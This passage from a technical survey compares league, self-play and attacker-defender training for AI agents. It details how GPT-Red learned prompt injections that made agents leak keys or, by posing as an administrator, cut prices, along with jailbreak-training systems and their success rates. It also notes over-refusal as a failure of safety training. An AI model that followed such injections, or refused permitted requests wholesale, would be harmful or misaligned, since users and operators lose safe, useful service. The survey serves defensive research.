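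The balanced policy a4 is the agent's best response to any of these mixtures. At p = 3, however, B's share rises to 89% and the specialist a2 scores 0.82, slightly more than a4. Against a2, the rule then puts 89% of the weight on C, so a3 becomes the best response, and the next step leads back to a1. The original loop returns even though all three simulators are in the store. This happens only if the agent trains all the way to a best response before the weights change, whereas AlphaStar keeps updating its win rates during training.

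Weighting strongly toward opponents that often beat the agent is useful when a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose the agent beats 99 of 100 stored opponents in 95% of games and the other, an exploiter, in only 10%. Equal shares give the exploiter 1% of the games. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, weighting by (1 − x) gives the exploiter 15%, and weighting by (1 − x)² gives it 77%. Vinyals and co-authors describe their default rule as a smooth approximation to maximizing the agent's worst-case score, whereas equal shares maximize its average score.

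### AlphaStar's ablations

To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained simplified versions on one map with one race. In the first comparison, they used only main agents and varied their opponents. They measured strength by Elo rating, which is higher for agents that win more, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
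|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritized past | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against the current version alone gave almost the highest rating, but on average at least one older version beat the newest one more than half the time. Mixing in past versions removed most of that weakness without reducing strength. Training only against past versions preserved old skills just as well but progressed much more slowly. Prioritizing among past opponents raised the rating by 130 points and hardly changed forgetting, so it mainly helped by speeding up learning. A developer who looked only at the ratings would see little reason to keep past versions.

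The second comparison started from the best of these versions and added exploiters:

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The population score is the result when two leagues play each other, each using its equilibrium mixture of players, so a league that is easy to exploit scores badly. The gains are large, but the test opponents for the ratings included exploiters from a full league run, which favours agents that trained with exploiters. Each exploiter also has its own training hardware, so the larger leagues probably used more computation. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so it is precise, but it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

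Vinyals and colleagues counted loops in the full league, meaning sets of three players in which each beat the next in a circle at least 70% of the time. The paper's extended data show about 3,000,000 loops that include at least one exploiter and about 200 made up only of main agents. Part of the difference arises because there were more exploiters than main agents, but if a quarter of the stored players were main agents, loops would still be more than 200 times rarer among them than in the rest of the league. In effect, the main agents improved steadily, and almost all the cycling involved exploiters.

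AlphaStar's online games against people don't show how exploitable it was, because its opponents didn't know they were playing it and so couldn't study it and plan against it. The Go programs described earlier also beat strong players but still lost to a trained adversary.

### A league of simulated customers

A main agent can practise against itself in StarCraft because both players have the same role. A customer service agent and its customer have different roles, so a customer service league would give the 35% self-play share to the newest simulator instead.

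The main exploiter would be a simulator that trains only against the current agent, and a validity check would keep it believable as a customer. Once it makes the agent fail often enough, or uses up its budget, the system would store a copy and restart it. This would repeat, throughout training, the test with a newly trained opponent described in the section on overfitting. A league exploiter would train against all the stored agents. If it found a tactic that none of them could handle, the weakness would probably come from something they share, such as the underlying language model.

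A reset would return the simulator to the weights it had after learning to imitate real customers, before it was trained to make the agent fail. This would undo odd habits as well as start a new search. A newly reset simulator may never beat a well-trained agent. One solution, suggested by AlphaStar's rule for main exploiters, is to let the simulator practise against older, weaker agents until it starts to win.

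*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each AlphaStar-style exploiter a goal to pursue, and its abstract reports that this made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses. Before training each simulator, a developer could similarly instruct it to try a particular tactic.

The win rate x is harder to define for customer service. In StarCraft, a loss means that the opponent played better, but a customer service agent may fail because the simulated customer was difficult or because the task was hard. Suppose the agent succeeds with an ordinary customer on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a difficult customer halves both figures. If the difficult customer is tested only on easy tasks and the ordinary customer only on hard ones, x is 0.475 for the difficult customer and 0.40 for the ordinary one. The (1 − x) rule would then send more training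 to the ordinary customer. The developer can avoid this by testing all simulators on the same tasks, or by dividing each success rate by the rate with an ordinary customer on those tasks. The second method gives 0.5 for the difficult customer and 1 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary customer gets no extra weight.

A task that the agent cannot complete causes a similar problem. Its x stays at zero, so the (1 − x) rule keeps giving it the maximum weight, while x(1 − x) gives it none. "Beating" a customer should mean completing the task safely, since otherwise an agent could raise x by refusing everyone.

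Researchers have tried several parts of a league with language models, but separately. ARLAS's attacker trains only against the latest agent, as a main exploiter does, but it is never reset. Active Attacks resets its attacker, though its targets are chat models without tools. CoER's attacker trains partly against past agents, roughly as a league exploiter does, and AdvSim2Real gives stored attacks the most weight when they succeed 50% of the time, like x(1 − x). None of these four systems trains both kinds of exploiter side by side or picks stored opponents by an up-to-date win rate. The compute required may be one reason, since AlphaStar needs only 55 million weights to play, while each of CoER's models has 9 billion.

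### GPT-Red: one attacker against many agents

The closest large example is OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained against many agents at once. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The population here consisted of agents, whereas AlphaStar trained many opponents around a few main agents.

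One round of training runs as follows.

1. The system picks a task, an agent from the population, a place where the attacker may write (usually a single tool result) and a harmful goal, such as leaking a key.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on that agent, reads the response and revises the text. These trial runs don't count towards the score.
3. The attacker submits a final injection. Automatic checks reject it, with zero reward, if it changes anything that a real attacker couldn't reach.
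4. The agent continues its task with the injection in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal, and the agent earns one for resisting and finishing the task. Both models then update.

Wallace and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that an attacker trained against only one agent often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against a population prevented this, especially when the agents resisted different attacks. No single attack then works on every agent, so the attacker has to find out which weakness its current opponent has. Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against nine frozen agents and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to individual agents.

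This is the best available comparison of one agent with many, but the researchers give no figures for the single-agent runs, and the nine-agent experiment had no single-agent version. Variety is also hard to measure. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a study of a loop with one attacker and one defender, considers whether an apparent loss of variety only reflects changes in attack length.

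Smaller controlled runs give some evidence about cycling. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the agent learned to resist that strategy. Simple attacks appeared early and elaborate ones late, which looks more like progress than a loop. When the researchers tested attacker checkpoints against agent checkpoints from other stages, later attackers were almost always better against every agent. The attacker had therefore kept its skills, but we can't tell from this whether the agents kept their old defences. Agents trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than agents trained against a frozen one.

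GPT-5.6 was not a member of this population. According to a companion announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company used GPT-Red to write injections for GPT-5.6's training only after GPT-Red had finished its own training. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for every production model since GPT-5.3, or since GPT-5.2 according to Wallace et al. Across releases, this is a slow form of alternating optimization, in which each new attacker trains against existing models and the next model trains against that attacker.

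OpenAI reports these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Success rate fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-Red's attacks in a replica of a public injection contest | Below 4% succeed against GPT-5.6 |
| Attacks, datasets and task areas left out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

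A direct injection arrives in a chat message, often the user's, and tries to override higher-priority instructions, so this test is the closest to a hostile user. The 0.05% figure means about one attempt in 2,000 succeeded. For the much harder test in the last row, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they left out all tasks in which an agent writes software. In the worst of these tests, GPT-5.6 failed almost half the time, although Wallace and co-authors note that scoring errors can keep even a perfect model below 100%. They write that robustness "remains far from solved".

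OpenAI produced all these figures and keeps GPT-Red internal, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides this training. The contest replica used GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on, so it didn't test GPT-5.6 against a newly trained opponent.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of the contest's scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Some of that advantage comes from being able to try out attacks on the agent first. GPT-5.5, which had no attack training, did about as well as the humans when it couldn't try out attacks first and much better when it could.

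For user simulators, the main limitation is that GPT-Red had less practice with multi-turn attacks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes it as weak at them and adds that human testers will continue to cover that gap. GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes requests by chat. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. But it did this by posing as an administrator, and a difficult customer with a genuine request would test different skills. OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6 does list mental health benchmarks with adversarial user simulations.

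### Cooperative partners

Most real customers want the agent to succeed, and an agent that trains only with hostile simulated customers may become suspicious of everyone. The poker program *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against ordinary players as well as strong ones. Its opponents come from a league of its strongest versions, its past checkpoints, and a fixed set of flawed players modelled on common human types.

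Fictitious co-play applies the idea of past opponents to partners who share the agent's goal. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested it in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. The method has two stages:

1. Train 32 partners separately, each playing with a copy of itself and starting from different random weights. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
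2. Freeze all 96 checkpoints and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

Separately trained partners develop different conventions, such as which side to pass on when two cooks meet. The three checkpoints represent beginners, average players and experts. Because the partners are frozen, the agent has to adapt to them. The old checkpoints serve a different purpose here than in an archive, since they stand for less skilled people and there is no opponent to cycle with.

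Removing the two earlier checkpoints had a large effect. The average number of soups delivered per game was:

| Test partner | All checkpoints | Final checkpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| Model imitating human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied trained agents not used in training | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Also varying the partners' network design didn't improve on the full method, but it raised deliveries with the human-like model from 4.7 to 7.0 when the earlier checkpoints were left out. In a study with 114 people, the agent trained with all the checkpoints delivered the most soup, and participants preferred it to the alternatives, including an agent trained with a model of human play. Strouse and colleagues caution that 32 partners may be far too few for more complex games.

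A simulated customer trained to cooperate could serve as the partner, but its early checkpoints would make poor beginners because they already write fluently. Later researchers also questioned whether completely unskilled partners are useful. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) assumes that people have at least basic skill and saves partners at 35%, 70% and 100% of the best reward. For customers, using models of different sizes or giving them different instructions may be a better way to vary skill, since the smaller models in MIMESIS's tests were harder to serve.

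No prominent study seems to have applied fictitious co-play to language-model agents. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) trains groups of language models to solve problems together, but each round uses the newly trained models instead of a frozen population. Yu and colleagues' Co-Training comes closer, but its simulators also keep changing. A developer could test fictitious co-play by freezing cooperative simulators from several separate training runs and giving them a fixed share of the agent's conversations alongside the exploiters.

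## Joint training without stored opponents

Leagues and opponent pools need extra compute. Several research groups have instead trained one attacker and one defender together without storing past opponents, and still produced much safer models. If cycling were common in language-model training, we would expect it to have spoiled some of these runs.

Cycling may well be rare here, because pretrained models start with broad skills, can adapt to each tactic as they read it, and usually train with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The runs are also short, sometimes only a few hundred updates, so skills have little time to fade. If so, a pool of past opponents uses compute to protect defences that the agent would have kept anyway. The ablations of ARLAS and CoER fit this view, because removing past opponents raised attack success by only two to three points.

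### How five systems couple the two sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model writes an attack and then answers it. As the attacker, the model rewrites a plain request to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it should refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. The two roles get opposite rewards, apart from small bonuses for the right format and for keeping the original intent. The researchers stopped each run after 200 updates.

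AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains separate attacker and defender models and updates both at every step, for up to 1,000 steps. Its judge model picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each, which the researchers found harder to exploit. The attacker wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The attacker gains nothing by making the defender write gibberish, which would be the easiest way to win if its reward were the opposite of the defender's.

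MAGIC and AdvGRPO (the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*) train the attacker and defender in turns, each against the other's latest frozen version. In multi-turn AdvGRPO, the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message. AgentSafeEvo, the only one of the five whose defender uses tools, updates both models from the same episodes.

None of the five trains against stored past opponents. The "Attack Pool" in Wen and colleagues' MAGIC contains only the worked examples used to prepare the attacker, which cover 20 ways to reword a request.

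### What may keep them steady

In all five systems, the trainer decides how many requests are harmful. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AgentSafeEvo start from equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The main purpose is to stop the defender from refusing everything, but a fixed mix also removes one cause of cycling. The refund loop depends on the simulator being free to switch between unjustified demands and valid claims. If the trainer used the three tactics equally often, the agent's best policy would be a4 from the start, and the simulator couldn't change that. The attacker can still vary how it disguises each kind of request, so a fixed mix prevents only some loops. A developer could do the same with user simulators by fixing the share of customers with valid claims.

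Self-RedTeam also passes half of its requests to the defender without rewriting them. Plain harmful requests make up a quarter of the defender's training throughout the run, so they act much like a fixed opponent.

AdvGame has something closer to a memory. Alongside each model, it keeps a second copy whose weights move a fraction γ of the way towards the newest weights after every update:

average_new = (1 − γ) × average_old + γ × newest weights.

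These averaged copies generate all the attacks and answers that the two models learn from. If γ is 0.1, for example, the average from ten updates ago still contributes 35% of the current one, so the opponent can't change abruptly. Weight averaging doesn't preserve each old opponent's tactics as fictitious play does, because it merges the old opponents into a single model.

The researchers changed one part of the system at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. Attack success rates in per cent on three sets of harmful requests were:

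| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full system | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker that doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| No averaged copies | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Without the averaged copies, training achieved only 33% to 43% of the full improvement. The researchers suggest that a model learning from its latest outputs may overfit to recent changes. This is evidence that joint training with no memory can work poorly, but the averages smooth each model's own practice as well as its opponent's behaviour, so we can't tell whether remembering the opponent is what helped.

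The attacker's learning mattered much less. In the third row, the attacker learned only to write in the required format, yet the defender got 82% to 99% of the full improvement. A developer who can get most of the benefit from a fixed opponent has less reason to worry about cycling or to build a pool of opponents.

Joint training may also widen the attacker's range of tactics. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, when an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender, one tactic came to account for 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender learned too, no tactic exceeded 30%. An attacker that mixes several tactics gives the defender some of the practice that a pool of stored opponents would provide.

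By contrast, the Microsoft researchers who developed AdvGRPO found that GRPO tends to make attacks much less varied during training, and that two recent remedies didn't solve the problem. This can make training look more stable than it is, because reinforcement learning can only reward tactics that the model tries. Suppose the refund simulator has settled on tactic B and tries C once in 10,000 conversations. A run of 25,000 conversations would include C only two or three times, probably too few for the simulator to learn to switch. The agent would stay at a2 and keep scoring 0.9, so training would seem to have converged, although a2 scores only 0.2 against C.

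Wang and colleagues hope that the extra weight AgentSafeEvo gives to tasks with varied results will keep both sides improving. The attacker writes several tasks from each starting idea, and the agent attempts each task several times. Each task then gets

weight = 1 + λ × (σ − average σ) / (largest distance of any σ from that average),

where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's rewards on the task. Suppose the agent always fails the first of three tasks (−2 each time), succeeds in half its attempts at the second (+2 or −2), and always succeeds at the third. The standard deviations are 0, 2 and 0, and with an invented λ of 0.5 the weights are 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75.

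The agent learns only from the second task, and the weight makes it learn more from that task. The attacker's advantages before weighting are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Weighting therefore cuts the attacker's incentive to write the hopeless task by a quarter, but adds no incentive to write the useful one, because multiplying an advantage of zero by 1.5 leaves it at zero. Like AlphaStar's x(1 − x) rule, the weight favours evenly matched contests. But it applies only to new tasks, so it can't bring back a tactic the attacker has dropped.

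### EAU: a controller that retunes the user

Cai and colleagues developed EAU for agents that work with users, a setting closer to customer service. EAU's controller, a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, reads the training logs and conversations at fixed intervals, then edits the simulated user, the rewards or the training settings while the run continues. An automatic check screens each edit before it takes effect.

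The controller works with two kinds of user. One follows explicit rules and gives a fixed reply to each kind of message, which allows precise control over what the user reveals and when. The other is a language model, which sounds more natural but may leak information or drift from its role. The system uses the rule-based user with probability ε and the language model otherwise. The controller can change ε, the rules, and the language model's persona and temperature.

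Nothing guarantees that earlier users will return to training. The controller's "experience pool" is a folder of notes on which changes helped, and it doesn't store old simulators. The controller can restore an old setting, and one of its runs included "reversal" tests, which presumably undid a change to check its effect. But neither ensures regular practice with old users, so the agent could still forget how to serve them.

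EAU beat the strongest earlier training method by about 15% overall on its benchmarks, but the gain came from better rewards and training settings as well as a changing user. EAU also lacks the direct conflict that drives cycling, because its controller is meant to make training informative and earns no reward when the agent fails. The result therefore supports adapting the user during training, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the user is a trained adversary.

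### When filtering the tasks matters more than the opponents

Joint training can also collapse in ways that storing old opponents might not prevent. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had one language model play two roles. The proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so the proposer benefits when the solver fails, much as an adversarial user simulator benefits when the agent fails.

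The researchers tested a filter that runs each program twice and rejects it unless it finishes and gives the same output both times. They also varied the rewards. The solver earned its reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other attempts at the same task. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has one definite answer. The solver's accuracy was:

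| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Matching the true output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreeing with itself | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Matching the true output | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreeing with itself | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Training worked under every reward tested when the filter was on, but no reward prevented a collapse on Python when it was off. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so even a reward for the true output became meaningless. A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In the artificial language, where outputs can't be ambiguous, a solver rewarded for the true output stayed near its starting accuracy without the filter.

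This happened even though the solver trained on a mixture of new and stored past tasks, weighted towards recent ones. Storing old proposers might even preserve the problem, since a proposer that writes broken tasks would keep supplying them. When the filter let through just 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward for agreeing with itself and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44.

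For a user simulator, the equivalent of a broken program is a customer whose task can't be completed. Sharma and colleagues penalise the simulator for invalid conversations, which discourages them, but the agent can still train on those that occur. If a customer never gives the order number and the agent guesses it correctly once in four attempts, GRPO will teach the agent to guess. The results of Pu and colleagues suggest leaving such conversations out of the agent's updates. However, programs are much easier to check than conversations, so a filter for user simulators would probably let more bad cases through.

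### Would these experiments have shown a cycle?

The main findings of the five attacker–defender systems do not include a cycle. The closest result comes from a version of AdvGame that used GRPO instead of preference comparisons, where rewards were erratic and the defender's performance declined. A cycle could cause this, but so could noisy rewards or badly chosen training settings. GRPO does not always have this effect, since AdvGRPO's developers trained until both sides' rewards had converged.

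The absence of a reported cycle means little if the tests could not have detected one. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame mainly tested the finished defender against published collections of attacks and automated attack programs. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, Self-RedTeam cut attack success against a 14-billion-parameter model from 74.2% to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for a model trained on fixed attacks. This improvement doesn't show whether the final defender still resists the attacks that its own attacker was using at update 50. AdvGame did test its trained attacker, which succeeded on 11.3% of harmful goals against the trained defender and 55.6% against the untrained model, with ten attempts at each goal. But the attacker and defender came from the same training step, so this result is a diagonal entry in a cross-play table and doesn't measure resistance to earlier attackers.

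The learning curves are better evidence against cycling. If both sides train at once and there is a large cycle, the attacker's success should rise again whenever an old tactic starts working. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender steadily improved, and by the end nearly all the defender's answers were harmless. These curves, averaged over three runs, make a fast, large cycle unlikely, but a smaller loss could still go unnoticed. If one tactic makes up 5% of the attacks and the defender's success against it falls from 90% to 30%, its overall success rate drops by only three points.

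A cycle could also take longer than the run. In the game f(x, y) = xy with a step size of 0.003, a full turn takes about 2,100 updates. If training starts at x = 1 and y = 0, the agent's score rises from 0 to 0.47 over the first 200 updates and begins to fall only after update 262. Self-RedTeam also lowered its learning rate on a schedule, to about a third of its initial value by the last update, which makes any training look more settled towards the end. We can't translate the toy game's step size into a language model's learning rate, so the example shows only that a smooth start doesn't rule out a cycle.

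If 200 updates are enough to produce a good agent, a developer can stop before a slow cycle appears. This is a fair argument for training without stored opponents, but it is weaker for a company that keeps retraining its agent against new simulators, because those short runs together amount to a long one.

The results may also carry over poorly to customer service. Four of the five defenders only have to reply to text, and they can refuse whenever a request looks harmful. Even in that setting, AdvGame's training made Llama3.1-8B refuse more harmless requests. It answered only 69.9% of those worded like attacks, down from 98.8%. The gains were also smaller in the test most like a difficult conversation, in which an attack program spreads a harmful request over several turns. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, that program succeeded on 38 of 50 goals before Self-RedTeam's training and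 33 after.

### What a decisive comparison would need

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train the same tool-using agent against the same user simulator, with and without past opponents. The experiment should include the following:

1. Train three versions with equal compute: one against the latest simulator only, one against a moving average of the simulator's weights, and one against a pool. The second would show whether smoothing alone is enough.
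2. Fix the share of customers with valid claims and use the same filter for invalid conversations in every version.
3. Save both models at every stage, including in the version that never reuses them, and fill in a cross-play table for each run afterwards.
4. Continue until the simulator has changed its main tactic several times, however many updates that takes.
5. Train a new simulator against each finished agent.
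6. Repeat the whole training run, not just the final test, with different random seeds.

Runs of that length would not need a pool if agents trained without one still handled their earliest simulators and did at least as well against new ones as agents trained with a pool. If they lost old defences that the pool-trained agents kept, testing the moving-average version would show whether a developer could recover those defences with fewer resources than a pool needs.

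The last step takes many training runs if the benefit is small. Suppose that attack success varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of two points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 points, about what ARLAS and CoER found, would then require about a dozen runs of each version. Three runs of each would be enough for a ten-point difference. The teams behind the existing systems could start with the cross-play tables, which need no new training if the teams have kept their checkpoints.
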